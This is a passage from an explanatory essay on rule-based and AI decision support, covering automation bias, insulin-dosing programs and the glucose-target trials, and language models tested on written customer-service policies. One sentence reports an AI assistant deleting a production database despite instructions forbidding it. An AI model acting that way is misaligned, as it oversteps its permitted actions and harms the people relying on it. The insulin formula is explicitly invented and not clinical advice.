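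A control group with no support also cannot show whether a critic is better than a program that does part of the work, but a pilot study with 32 certified technologists compared the two. One version of the system completed subtasks on request, and the other monitored the technologists and criticised their analyses as they worked. The version that completed subtasks produced a 29% increase in errors. As with the flight planner, people did worse when the computer gave them finished work.

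Crossing out is reliable only if an antibody reacts visibly with every cell carrying its antigen, which does not always happen. Suppose the patient in the invented case also has an antibody to Jka, too weak to make donor 3's cells clump. The table looks the same, so crossing out still leaves only K. The blood bank then avoids donors with K but may supply blood with Jka, and the patient's second antibody could destroy the transfused cells.

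A critic built around crossing out could make this worse. If the technologist kept Jka on the list because the patient had reacted badly to an earlier transfusion, the critic would wrongly recommend removing it. If the technologist removed it, the critic would display no warning, and the technologist could take that as approval, just as a doctor may assume a prescription is safe because no alert appeared.

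Even so, a technologist can resist a bad comment more easily than a pilot can resist a bad route. By the time the critic flags a step, the technologist has studied the reactions, has a reason for each decision, and can check the step in question. The pilot gets a complete route before looking for problems. The technologist's advantage depends on reading the comments, which people may not do if the critic flags too much, and on doing the whole analysis themselves, which takes time. AIDA's success over four cases shows that the critic helped overall, but a designer would want separate results for weak antibodies, because the strategy itself is at fault there.

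### Automation bias

These effects are usually called automation bias. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, use the term for clinicians who accept an automated system's guidance and stop looking for confirming evidence. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system advises that a case is normal. They also describe automation complacency, in which people are least likely to catch an imperfect system's errors when it has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once, and at the end of a shift.

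The definition fits the first flight problem fairly well, since most pilots who received a proposal checked it briefly and did not work out an alternative. The definition also fits the technicians who followed a repair program's instructions without forming their own view of the fault. But it does not fit the Texas problem, where nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version kept looking for alternatives. The proposal affected these pilots because they fell back on it when they found a fault in another route. Training pilots only to look for alternatives would have taught these nine to do what they were already doing.

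Complacency may have contributed. The automatic version had given the pilots two reasonable proposals before they reached the Texas problem, so they had good reason to expect another. All the pilots had the problems in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate this effect from the difficulty of the Texas problem.

Recent research on people working with AI looks much more favourable. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Of these, 121 reported positive results on their own measures, which ranged from accuracy to users' acceptance. Among the 87 studies that compared people with and without AI, 76 reported a benefit. For example, AI helped junior radiologists find hip fractures and sped up the transfer of some stroke patients.

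Strong and colleagues warned against treating these counts as an estimate of how well such teams work. The studies measured different things, many took place in controlled settings, and few followed what happened to patients. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, only four judged success by patients' clinical outcomes. Fifty-seven studies measured trust, but 41 of them relied mainly on what users said about themselves. Someone who reports being sceptical of a program may still accept its bad advice. Layton's pilots gave the flight planner very favourable reviews, and one predicted that his colleagues would strongly resist giving it up.

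A study can also find an average benefit when a system fails as it did in the Texas problem. Suppose doctors working alone judge 90% of 1,000 scans correctly, and the program's range covers 950 of them. With the program's help, the doctors get 96% of those 950 right, but only half of the 50 outside its range. They judge 937 scans correctly instead of 900, so the study reports a clear benefit, but on the 50 unusual scans they judge only 25 correctly instead of 45. A study would have to include enough unusual cases, and report their results separately, to detect this drop.

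Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. In the review, 53 studies considered explanations or ways of communicating uncertainty, and 38 of them reported that these made the AI's output easier to interpret and diagnoses more accurate. But 22 found that the format mattered, and that some explanations added mental effort or led people to rely too much on the AI because they overestimated its certainty. MYCIN's critics wanted programs to give better reasons for their advice, but the flight planner could have truthfully explained that the eastern route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation, and that might have persuaded more pilots to take it.

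Designers will have to deal with this problem because the law increasingly relies on people to catch a system's errors. As Strong and colleagues note, the European Union's AI Act calls for oversight of high-risk systems by people who can monitor them effectively and intervene. The flight experiments suggest that an expert at the screen provides only weak oversight if the program has already framed the choice.

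### From the experiments to everyday work

Layton and colleagues tested only ten pilots on each version, and only one problem had a plainly poor proposal. The shares of 10%, 30% and 40% are therefore weak evidence of how often pilots in general would accept bad advice, and even weaker evidence about doctors. Each pilot worked alone, at a desk, with a tool he had learned that day. A real crew has a second pilot and can talk to dispatchers and controllers, any of whom might object to flying between two severe storms. But a real crew may also be tired or rushed, which would make a ready-made route more tempting.

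Many current programs in Strong and colleagues' review learned from examples, and some can report how confident they are. If the planner had marked its Texas route as doubtful, pilots might have examined the storms more closely. Challen and colleagues recommended that a program decline to make a prediction when its confidence is low, but a program can also be confident about a case unlike any it has learned from.

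Dispatchers who use a tool every day may learn when to ignore it. The magazine Aerospace America reports that during a six-month trial from mid-2020, Alaska Airlines' dispatchers accepted 32% of the route changes suggested by a program called Flyways. They didn't approve everything, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they chose well. If 40 of every 100 suggestions were worth taking, the 32 they accepted could all have been good, or 12 could have been good and 20 poor.

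Blood banks offer a similar check on the laboratory experiments, in which both students and working technologists made mistakes. *Procedural errors in antibody identification* (2020) reviewed 1,057 real investigations from one year. Staff departed from protocol in 41 of them (3.9%), but none ended in a wrong identification. Reviewers may have missed a wrong answer, particularly one caused by a weak antibody. Still, if staff had been making wrong identifications in three of every 1,000 investigations, the chance of a year without any would have been only about 4%.

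Mistakes this rare make a critic hard to test in ordinary use. Suppose technologists make one wrong identification in 1,000, and the critic halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 47,000 investigations with the critic and as many without it. At 1,057 investigations a year, that laboratory would take almost 90 years to collect both sets.

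## Insulin dosing programs: correct doses for a target later given up

In the early 2000s, many intensive care specialists believed that lowering patients' blood glucose to normal would help them survive. Some hospitals used computer programs to calculate the insulin doses this required. The programs could do this well, and doctors could measure a patient's glucose within minutes. But like the blood bank, doctors had too little evidence to tell whether a treatment prevented a few deaths in every hundred. Later trials gave them good reason to abandon the target.

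### How a program chooses the next dose

Severe illness makes the body produce more glucose and respond less to insulin, so many patients in intensive care have high blood glucose even if they do not have diabetes. A nurse can lower it with a continuous drip of insulin into a vein. After each measurement, a dosing program uses a rule to calculate the next drip rate from the new glucose level, the trend since the last measurement and the target range.

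*Intensive versus Conventional Glucose Control in Critically Ill Patients* (Finfer, Chittock and colleagues, 2009) describes a short rule for giving insulin in the NICE-SUGAR trial. Staff started insulin if a patient's glucose rose above 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), and reduced and then stopped it if the level dropped below 144 mg/dL.

A program can also use a formula. The following example is invented and is not clinical advice. It adds 1 unit of insulin an hour for every 50 mg/dL by which predicted glucose exceeds the middle of the target range, and subtracts insulin in the same proportion if predicted glucose is too low.

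1. The nurse enters a reading of 160. An hour ago the reading was 170, and the patient is getting 3 units an hour.
2. Glucose is falling by 10 an hour, so the program expects a reading of 150 in an hour's time if the dose stays the same.
3. The target range is 81 to 108, with its middle at about 95. The expected reading is 55 too high.
4. Dividing 55 by 50 gives 1.1, so the program recommends 4.1 units an hour.

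A patient at 130 whose glucose is falling by 30 an hour will soon reach 100 without any change in insulin, so the formula adds only 0.1 units. If it ignored the trend, it would add 0.7 units and risk sending the glucose far too low.

Suppose the doctor changes the target range to 140 to 180, whose midpoint is 160. The expected reading of 150 is now 10 below the midpoint, so the program recommends 2.8 units an hour instead of 4.1. Both doses are correct for their targets. The program contains no reason to prefer one target to the other, just as MYCIN contained no reason for its tetracycline rule.

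Software can keep blood glucose closer to a target than people do. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients* reports a trial of 1,550 patients that compared the LOGIC-Insulin program with trained nurses. Each hospital used its own target range, either 80 to 110 or 90 to 145 mg/dL. The researchers scored every patient with a penalty index that rises when glucose is above or below the hospital's range. The median penalty was 10.8 with the software and 17.1 with the nurses. But the index doesn't measure whether the range is good for patients, so a program could score perfectly with a range that harms them.

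### The trial that favoured tight control

Doctors had known for years that patients with high glucose were more likely to die. Critical Care Reviews' *Leuven 1* notes that observational studies had also linked high glucose to infections and organ failure, but that no controlled trial had tested whether lowering it helped intensive care patients.

Greet Van den Berghe's team in Leuven, Belgium, ran that trial in a surgical intensive care unit. They randomly assigned 1,548 patients to a target of 80 to 110 or one of 180 to 200, according to Wiki Journal Club's *Leuven Surgical Trial*. *Intensive insulin therapy in critically ill patients* (Van den Berghe, Wouters and colleagues, 2001) reported that with the low target, which doctors call tight control, there were 34% fewer deaths in hospital, 46% fewer bloodstream infections and 41% fewer cases of kidney failure that required dialysis or similar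 treatment.

The same team then tested tight control on 1,200 patients in the hospital's medical intensive care unit. This time, tight control reduced complications but not deaths. *Intensive glucose control in critically ill adults* explains that many professional organisations recommended tight control mainly because of these two trials. Competent specialists therefore endorsed the target before anyone had strong evidence against it, although the evidence for a survival benefit came from a single surgical unit.

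### NICE-SUGAR

Between 2004 and 2008, Finfer and colleagues randomly assigned 6,104 patients in 42 hospitals, mostly in Australia and New Zealand, to tight or conventional control. For both groups, staff followed a computerised treatment algorithm on a secure website.

| | Tight control | Conventional control |
|---|---|---|
| Target (mg/dL) | 81 to 108 | 180 or less |
| Patients who received insulin | 97.2% | 69.0% |
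| Average glucose during treatment (mg/dL) | 115 | 144 |
| Severe low glucose, 40 mg/dL or less | 206 of 3,016 (6.8%) | 15 of 3,014 (0.5%) |
| Deaths within 90 days | 829 of 3,010 (27.5%) | 751 of 3,012 (24.9%) |

Tight control led to roughly one extra death for every 38 patients. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in death rates runs from 0.4 to 4.8 percentage points, so the true harm could be small. The difference at 28 days was smaller and could easily have been due to chance. The staff knew which group each patient was in, which could have affected their other treatment decisions but hardly the recording of deaths.

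Doctors in one unit would have seen the improvement in glucose every day, but they could not have discovered the harm by watching their own patients. A unit that treated 100 such patients a year would expect about 25 deaths with conventional control and 27 or 28 with tight control, but chance alone often moves the yearly count by four in either direction.

The algorithm brought average glucose well below the conventional group's 144, but not quite into the target range. Finfer and colleagues acknowledged that a substantial proportion of patients stayed modestly above the range. NICE-SUGAR therefore shows that a program can lower glucose substantially, as intended, while more patients die, but not what would have happened with perfect control.

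### Why lower glucose may not save lives

High glucose can predict death without causing it, so lowering it may not save lives. Suppose a hospital has 100 mildly ill patients with a glucose of about 120, of whom 10 die, and 100 severely ill patients with a glucose of about 200, of whom 40 die. The patients with high glucose are four times as likely to die, but suppose the severe illness causes both the high glucose and the deaths. A program that lowers everyone's glucose to 95 then prevents none of the 50 deaths. If its insulin also causes one fatal episode of low glucose, 51 patients die, even though the program's records show good glucose control in all 200.

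Finfer and colleagues described high glucose as a "perceived risk factor" and warned that treating such a factor may have profound effects beyond it. In NICE-SUGAR, 345 patients in the tight group and 269 in the conventional group died of cardiovascular causes. That difference of 76 is almost as large as the difference of 78 in deaths from all causes. The investigators considered whether insulin might have harmed the heart and circulation, but they could not tell from the trial whether the harm came from the lower glucose, the extra insulin, the episodes of low glucose or something else.

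*Dysglycemia in the critically ill patient* describes a later analysis of low glucose in the same trial. Of the patients who never had a low glucose episode, 23.5% died, compared with 28.5% of those who had a moderate episode (40 to 70 mg/dL) and 35.4% of those who had a severe one. Severe episodes alone cannot explain the extra deaths in the tight group. That group had 191 more patients with a severe episode, and even if those episodes caused the whole difference between 23.5% and 35.4%, they would account for only about 23 deaths.

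Milder episodes could matter more because they were so common. About 45% of all patients had low glucose at some point, and 82.4% of those were in the tight group, which had about 1,760 more such patients than the conventional group. Five extra deaths per 100 of these additional patients would come to about 88 deaths, more than the 78 that need explaining. This is an upper estimate, because sepsis and liver failure make low glucose more likely and also kill directly. Still, the link does not seem to be entirely due to sicker patients. *Severe and multiple hypoglycemic episodes are associated with increased risk of death*, an analysis of another trial of computerised tight control, found that the link remained after allowing for how ill patients were on admission.

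### Poor control and intravenous feeding

Defenders of tight control can accept the NICE-SUGAR figures and still argue that the low target was right. They can argue that the trial's patients died because staff controlled their glucose badly, and that a better program would have saved them. *Impact of tight blood glucose control within normal fasting ranges*, the published plan for a later trial, notes that critics had called NICE-SUGAR's method of controlling glucose potentially unreliable. Hospitals in NICE-SUGAR used whatever bedside or laboratory analysers they already had, so a program could have calculated the correct dose for an inaccurate reading.

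The rates of severe low glucose give this argument only limited support. *The impact of early hypoglycemia and blood glucose variability on outcome* reports rates of 5.1% in the first Leuven trial and 18.7% in the second. The rate in NICE-SUGAR was 6.8%, so by this measure its glucose control was not unusually bad.

The quality of control is also hard to separate from the choice of target. Suppose a mistaken reading leads to a dose that lowers a patient's glucose by 60 mg/dL more than intended. A patient whose glucose should have been 95 drops to 35, which is severe hypoglycemia, while one who should have been at 160 drops to 100, which is harmless. Ordinary hospitals make such mistakes, so a target that is safe only with exceptionally good control is worse for them, even if it would be ideal for a perfect program.

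The other defence is that patients in Leuven were fed differently. Staff there fed them through a vein soon after admission (early parenteral nutrition), whereas in NICE-SUGAR about 70% of the calories went into the gut. Feeding through a vein can supply a lot of glucose, so the insulin in Leuven may have protected patients from excess glucose that their treatment had helped to cause. If so, the low target could have been right for those patients but wrong for patients fed differently. This would then be a changed scenario, like the lavender in the greenhouse, and the repair would be to add a condition about feeding.

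The two trials also compared tight control with different alternatives. Leuven's comparison group had a target of 180 to 200, while NICE-SUGAR's conventional patients averaged 144. Both results could be true if moderate glucose is safer than either extreme. The type of patient is a less promising explanation. Leuven's patients were surgical, but tight control did not help NICE-SUGAR's surgical patients either. Of those under tight control, 24.5% died, compared with 19.8% under conventional control.

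### TGC-Fast

The Leuven researchers organised a trial at several hospitals, TGC-Fast, that removed both suspected causes to see whether they mattered. They expected tight control to be safe and effective if staff used a well-tested program and did not feed patients through a vein early on. Delaying such feeding had become standard practice by then.

The trial admitted patients who could not eat and who needed a line in an artery and another in a large central vein. Researchers randomly assigned them to one of two approaches:

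- For tight control, staff aimed for 80 to 110 and followed the LOGIC-Insulin software.
- For liberal control, staff gave insulin only if glucose rose above 215, and then aimed for 180 to 215.

Staff measured glucose in arterial blood with a blood gas analyser, and switched to blood from a fingertip or similar source only when the patient no longer needed the arterial line. They gave insulin as a continuous drip through the central line. These methods avoided the mixture of equipment that critics had faulted in NICE-SUGAR.

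*Tight Blood-Glucose Control without Early Parenteral Nutrition in the ICU* (Gunst, Debaveye and colleagues, 2023) reported that tight control did not shorten the time patients needed intensive care, and that deaths within 90 days were similar in the two groups. UZ Leuven concluded in its statement on the trial, *First week without IV feed on intensive care* (2023), that patients need less insulin if staff do not feed them through a vein early on. Van den Berghe was one of the trial's two supervisors, so the result came from researchers who had expected tight control to help.

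This is strong evidence that better control alone would not have made the low target save lives. It fits the feeding explanation better, because the patients did not get the early intravenous feeding that might have made tight control useful in 2001. But it does not prove that explanation, since the trial had no comparison group that did get it.

The trial also did not confirm the harm seen in NICE-SUGAR. Better glucose control may have prevented that harm, or the comparison may have hidden it. Liberal control allowed glucose up to 215, and if that was slightly harmful too, the two groups could have had similar death rates even though an intermediate target would have been better. Either way, a hospital has little reason to aim for 80 to 110 if doing so takes more insulin and work without saving lives.

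### What the guidelines recommend

When the NICE-SUGAR results came out, Dean Chittock, one of the trial's investigators, said that professional organisations would have to adjust their recommendations (Medical Xpress, *New study set to change how critically ill patients are treated*, 2009). The American associations of endocrinologists and diabetes specialists changed their target for critically ill patients that year. *Screening and management of hospital hyperglycemia in non-critical patients* recounts that the result also led specialists to adopt a range of 140 to 180 for hospital patients who were not critically ill. This extended the new target to patients NICE-SUGAR had not included.

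The Society of Critical Care Medicine's current guideline, *Guidelines on Glycemic Control for Critically Ill Children and Adults* (Honarmand, Sirimaturos and Hirshberg, 2024), suggests against a glucose target of 80 to 139 for adults, compared with one of 140 to 200. The stated reason is to reduce the risk of low glucose, not to improve survival. The guideline still favours programs that help nurses reach a target, and suggests a protocol with an explicit decision support tool over one without.

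The American Diabetes Association takes a similar position. Its 2025 standards recommend a glucose goal of 140 to 180 for most critically ill patients, and allow a stricter one for selected patients if staff can achieve it without significant episodes of low glucose. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, the 2026 standards recommend starting or strengthening treatment when glucose is at least 180 twice within 24 hours.

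There may be no single best range for all patients. Honarmand and colleagues cite observational evidence that patients may do better with a target closer to their usual glucose before they fell ill. They recommend trials of these personal targets but do not recommend adopting them. This caution is sensible because tight control also began with an observed link between glucose and survival.

### How long hospitals took to change

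Someone can change the target in an insulin program by editing two numbers, while a new product at DEC could require changes to many of XCON's rules. Hospitals could therefore have changed their targets quickly after 2009, but evidence from the United States suggests that many did not.

Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care Units*, examined the records of 353,464 patients in 113 American units from 2001 to 2012. They counted a patient as tightly controlled if the most extreme glucose reading on the first day was between 80 and 110. Before the first Leuven trial, 17.2% of patients met this standard. The share then rose by 1.7% of its value each quarter, which would have brought it to between 25% and 28% by the time of NICE-SUGAR. It did not change in the almost four years between NICE-SUGAR and the end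 of 2012.

Low glucose did immediately become less common, by 22.4% of its previous rate, but doctors may have become more careful without giving up the target. Counting patients with glucose between 80 and 110 is also only a rough guide to what the programs were doing, because some patients have normal glucose on their first day without any insulin. So a hospital could have changed its protocol in 2010 and still had many patients in that range.

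*Trends in practice of blood glucose control in critically ill patients* (2015) combined a survey about local guidelines with records from seven Dutch units between 2008 and 2014. These units, by contrast, raised their glucose thresholds after NICE-SUGAR and the revised international sepsis guidelines of 2012, and average glucose rose. Practice changed more often after a unit had revised its own guideline than after a trial or an international guideline appeared. This suggests that most staff acted on the published evidence only after it had been made into a local rule.

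*Glycaemic control in Australia and New Zealand* found that units in the two countries had not adopted tight control before NICE-SUGAR, despite the recommendations of the time. They were already treating patients much as the trial treated its conventional group, so they had little to change when its results came out. After 2009 their reluctance looked like good judgement, though in 2005 it could have looked like a failure to follow the evidence.

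### Two kinds of shifted goal

The purpose of a patient's treatment can change, just as the purpose of the schedule changed when the owner of the invented paint factory promised to deliver urgent orders quickly. In NICE-SUGAR, doctors stopped the trial treatment for 231 patients because these patients had been moved to palliative care, which aims at comfort instead of survival. Nobody had learned anything new about insulin, but these patients no longer needed a treatment meant to prolong their lives, and frequent blood tests could have made them less comfortable.

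The change in the program's target after 2009 was different because its purpose stayed the same. Doctors still wanted their patients to survive, but they had learned from the trial that a glucose of 81 to 108 mg/dL was a poor stand-in for survival.

An organisation has to look for these changes in different ways. It can discover that people want something new by asking them. But intensive care doctors asked about their aims in 2005 would have said that they wanted patients to live, and many would have added that tight control was the way to achieve it. To learn otherwise, researchers had to give patients different targets and count the deaths. A hospital that used the same target for everyone could not have learned this from its own records, because it had no other target to compare.

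Storing the reason with the rule would have helped only a little. A program could have stated that normal glucose improves survival, citing the first Leuven trial, but doctors who read this before 2009 would have been more confident in the target. Once NICE-SUGAR appeared, a hospital could have found and reviewed every rule that depended on that statement.

This is only partly a case of correct rules. The dosing rules were correct for holding glucose in a given range, but the belief that the low range would save lives was probably mistaken for most patients. Competent specialists had endorsed that belief on the strength of a randomised trial, so the target counts as correct only by the standard of what specialists endorsed at the time. The drought in the greenhouse is a clearer case, since the 20% rule did produce the largest crop. If the feeding explanation is right, though, the low target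 may also have been good for the patients in the first Leuven trial.

A strict target may also suit one purpose but not another. *Strict glycemic control to prevent surgical site infections in gastroenterological surgery* notes that several pooled analyses have confirmed the harm of very strict control in critically ill patients, measured by deaths. Among patients who are not critically ill, a 2012 review found fewer infections with more intensive control, although its studies' intensive targets ranged from 100 to 180. A surgeon whose patients rarely die but often get infected wounds could reasonably choose a lower target than an intensive care doctor, and both could use the same program.

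## Language models given correct written rules

A hospital can change the target in an insulin program by editing two numbers. If a language model gave the advice instead, staff could write the new target as a sentence. A language model is a program trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next, which also lets it converse and follow written instructions. Companies now use such models to serve customers under policies written in ordinary language.

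An inference engine needs facts in the form its rules use. If an airline's rule depends on whether a flight's status is "cancelled", somebody has to enter that word. A language model reads the policy and the passenger's message and judges whether the policy covers the case, so the passenger can write that the airline "scrapped" the flight even though no rule uses that word.

The disadvantage is that a language model may not follow the rule. An inference engine always applies rules as written, which is partly why the greenhouse rules were correct. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. When a model given correct written rules does harm, the first thing to check is whether it applied them.

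### How the customer-service tests work

Developers often measure this with τ-bench (tau-bench), a set of tests from the company Sierra. The tests date from June 2024, according to Sierra's announcement *𝜏³-Bench*. Each task has a written policy, a database of invented customers and their orders or flights, and a set of tools, which are commands for looking up or changing records. A second language model plays the customer, using a description of what the customer wants that the model under test cannot see.

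The model under test reads the policy, talks to the customer and uses the tools until the conversation ends. A program then compares the final database with the one the correct actions would have produced. In some tasks it also checks that the model's reply contains a particular fact, such as a price. The model gets no credit if a required refund is missing from the database, even if the conversation was polite and convincing.

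Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the tests repeat each task and measure pass^k, the share of tasks that a model solves in all of k separate attempts. A model with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^1 of 80% but a pass^4 of 0.8^4, or 41%. A model that always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 20 has a pass^4 of 80%. The second model is much easier to manage, because its owner can find the 20 tasks and give them to a person.

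### A task with the wrong answer

One airline task concerns a passenger with a delayed flight. Under the policy, the model may issue a certificate as compensation for a delay only after it has changed or cancelled the reservation. The model should proceed like this:

1. It looks up the passenger's details.
2. It finds out that the passenger does not want to change or cancel the flight.
3. It concludes that the policy does not allow a certificate.
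4. It declines to issue one and leaves the database as it was.

But the answer key required a certificate for $150, so a model could pass the task only by breaking the policy in the same way. Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SABER*, found this mistake when they audited the tests at Amazon. They also found a shop task whose answer key exchanged a product for an identical one, although the policy required a different version. In both cases the policy was sound, but the people who prepared the answers had misapplied it.

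Such mistakes were common in the first version. Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page from a university leaderboard for AI systems, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Some have answer keys that include cancelling flights the policy forbids cancelling. Others request actions that are impossible because the dates are in the past. Sierra has since adopted many corrections from Amazon's audit and from other users.

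Later versions also contain errors. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts review 112 attempts at tasks from the second version, and the experts disagreed with 11 of the verdicts. The paper describes these tasks as the retail set, but one example clearly involves flight bookings. In that example, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of the others. The model correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708, but the answer key gave $1,628, which included reservations the customer was cancelling. In another example, a customer wanted to return two orders, and the model passed the conversation to a human without processing the returns. The attempt was marked as a success because the model left the database unchanged, which matched the expected result.

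Vaghasiya and colleagues were promoting their own test, so they had a reason to look hard for faults. Even by their count, the faults change the overall score only modestly. Eight of the 11 disputed verdicts were undeserved failures and three were undeserved passes, so correcting them would raise the model's score by five tasks out of 112, or about 4.5 percentage points.

### How often models follow the policy

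Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists results for 13 systems on the 26 airline tasks left after removing the faulty ones. The most accurate system solved 83.1%, and the least accurate solved 32.1%. Each task is worth almost four percentage points, so small differences between systems mean little.

The page also reports a consistency score for each system. If a system solves a task in a share p of its attempts, its score for that task is (2p − 1)^2, which is 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, 0 if it succeeds half the time, and 0.36 if it succeeds four times out of five. The most accurate system averaged 0.77, while an inference engine given the same facts each time would score 1. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two sets of tasks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years of releases, even as accuracy rose.

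Models did much worse when they had to find the rules first. *τ-Knowledge* (2026) introduced an imaginary bank with 698 documents on 71 topics. The model has to search the documents for the relevant policy, and some of its tools appear only there. Sierra reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model at the time, completed about 25% of the tasks. When the testers supplied exactly the documents each task required, the best result was only 40%.

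In a newer result from May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% on single attempts and 20.6% on pass^4, which requires success on all four attempts at a task, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, which summarises Sierra's figures. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^4 would have been about 2%, so it must have solved some tasks reliably and others almost never. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and the current best score may well be higher.

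Models that complete only 40% of tasks with the right documents may still apply most rules correctly, because one mistake can make a whole task fail. To handle a disputed payment, a model may have to choose the right procedure, block the customer's card, register the dispute and lend the customer the money in the meantime, all in the right order. A model that got each of five steps right 83% of the time would complete only 39% of such tasks. The final database shows that something went wrong, but someone has to read the conversation to find out whether the model misunderstood a rule or forgot a step.

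### Who misreads whom

Some of the photocopier's users would probably have done better with a language model. They could have asked which part was the document cover, and the model could have described it in other words. The greenhouse assistant could have mentioned that the gauge had two scales. But the τ-bench tests cannot show whether people misread a model's questions less often, because the customer in those tests is also a language model, with no gauge to misread and no habits from an older copier.

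The tests do show that the model can misread the customer. In the realistic version of Sierra's voice tests, the simulated customer has an accent and calls from a noisy place on a poor line. Models often misheard a name or one letter of a code, could not confirm who the customer was, and failed everything that followed. Three voice systems completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean sound and 26% to 38% in realistic conditions. Models that worked in text and reasoned before answering completed about 85%.

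Cuadron and colleagues tried to catch misunderstandings before they did damage. In their system, a second model detects actions that would change the database, which make up about one step in six. It sends the customer a plain description of each one to confirm, and repeats the main instructions to the first model. They chose these actions because mistakes in them did the most harm. In the airline tasks, each extra or missing change to the database cut the odds of success for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 by 96%, against 19% for each extra or missing lookup. Part of that gap comes from the scoring program, which compares databases and so doesn't detect unwanted lookups.

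The confirmations and reminders improved results for every main model tested. Confirmation works when the customer can recognise the mistake, for example when the model is about to charge the wrong credit card. It would not have helped with the delayed flight, because a passenger offered $150 that the policy doesn't allow would confirm.

The evidence shows that misinterpretation now occurs in the model, which has to interpret both the customer and the policy. These tests do not show how often real people misunderstand the model.

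### Models that write the rules

A developer can also have a language model draft if-then rules and let an inference engine apply them. This restores the guarantee that the program applies the rules as written, and it reduces the work of interviewing specialists. However, the model may change a rule's meaning when translating it.

Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, used Claude Opus 4.5 to translate British guidelines on diagnosing pancreatic and lung cancer. The model first listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, and finally wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with the original. Most of the pancreatic cancer rules were correct, but only about 55% of the lung cancer ones were. They found several kinds of error:

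- The most common was a missing detail. For example, the model left out the word "urgent", or wrote that a patient needed surveillance without naming the disease.
- It lost the order of events. The guideline recommends a scan before draining the bile duct, but the model did not represent the draining as a separate step.
- It produced no rule for some statements, such as one about the scanning services each regional cancer alliance should have.
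- It rarely invented content. In the pancreatic cancer rules it did so once, replacing an ordinary CT scan with a special type that appeared often in the nearby text.

Gupta and colleagues then ran the pancreatic cancer rules on descriptions of 20 patients. About 89% of the program's recommendations were right, but it produced only about 77% of those it should have made. It missed one recommendation for all seven patients who should have received it, a pattern these averages don't show. A clinician reading the program's output would be unlikely to notice the omission, as with a hospital alert that never appears.

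Gupta and colleagues attributed most of the mistakes on patients to the language model leaving out facts or including unnecessary ones when it extracted them from the descriptions. The program also treats any fact it does not have as false. One rule is to offer a scan to people with an abnormal pancreas but no jaundice, and if a record does not mention jaundice, the program treats the patient as having none. Gupta and colleagues concluded that experts would still have to review the rules and that the system was not ready for use with patients.

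A rule can also run without error and measure the wrong thing. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes tests of a model from January 2024 on statements written like laws. When the model invented a function that did not exist, the code failed to run and the error was obvious. But for three of the four main statements, the code ran and the tester accepted it, although it was wrong. In one, about a satellite and the International Space Station, the distance function ignored altitude, so it gave a distance of zero between a point on the ground and one 400 kilometres above it. Newer models should do better, but the mistake resembles the greenhouse gauge, because the number accurately measures something other than what the rule was meant to measure.

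In *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) directly compared the two ways of applying a rule. In one, a language model read the patient's record and applied the guideline itself. In the other, the model only extracted the facts, and a rule program made the decision. On one set of cases, the rule program reached the guideline's conclusion 96.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for the best setup in which the same model decided. Several copies of the model discussing the case did worse (77.2%) than a single model working alone (83.2%). On another set, where the guideline often left several options open, the rule program was less than half a percentage point ahead.

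The comparison favours the rule program because the models that applied the guidelines were small, with about eight billion parameters. The far more powerful GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 helped write the rules, which the researchers then checked. The results therefore do not show that Astra or Opus would apply a guideline worse than the program.

The rule program also did not remove the need to interpret records. When it had to work out the exact stage of a lung cancer from facts that a small model had extracted, it was right in at most 31.9% of cases. That was better than any alternative Lu and colleagues tried, but the model had probably extracted many wrong facts from correct records, much as a technician might enter the wrong voltage into an expert system.

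### New instructions and new data

Challen and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that rules can be easier to update than systems that learn from examples. If doctors suddenly stop using a drug because it is found to be dangerous, someone can rewrite the rule that recommends it. A system that learned from past prescriptions may keep recommending the drug, and nobody can retrain it properly until there are enough records of patients on the replacement drug.

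They treated this as part of a wider problem that includes distributional shift, a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it receives in use. Changed scenarios can therefore cause errors in programs without written rules too. One system for reading eye scans worked with one make of scanner but not another. A system that predicted sudden kidney injury gave more false alarms as the condition became less common.

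A language model that takes written instructions has features of both rule-based and learned systems. It learned from data, but its owner can change the policy it reads without retraining it. The τ-bench results are evidence that a model can apply a policy supplied this way. The companies in the benchmark are fictional, so the models had to apply rules supplied for the test, and the best system did so in most of the airline tasks. *Learning on the Job* (2026) points out that most organisations likewise have internal knowledge that was never part of a model's training.

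But a rule that is merely new is easier to follow than one that contradicts what the model has learned. A language model trained mostly on medical texts from before 2009 would have seen many recommendations to keep blood glucose between 80 and 110. If its instructions set a target of 140 to 180, it might follow them in simple cases but return to the old range in a long conversation. Cuadron and colleagues found that models made more errors as conversations grew longer, partly because they acted on outdated constraints. To test Challen's case properly, researchers would have to reverse a familiar rule and check whether the model's answers changed in every situation the new rule covered and in no others.

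The contrast also makes rules seem easier to update than they are. Rewriting XCON's rules took a large department, and many American intensive care units seem to have kept a glucose target that they could have changed in minutes. At the imaginary bank, an employee who updates a fee in one of the 698 documents may leave the old fee in another, and the model then has to choose between them.

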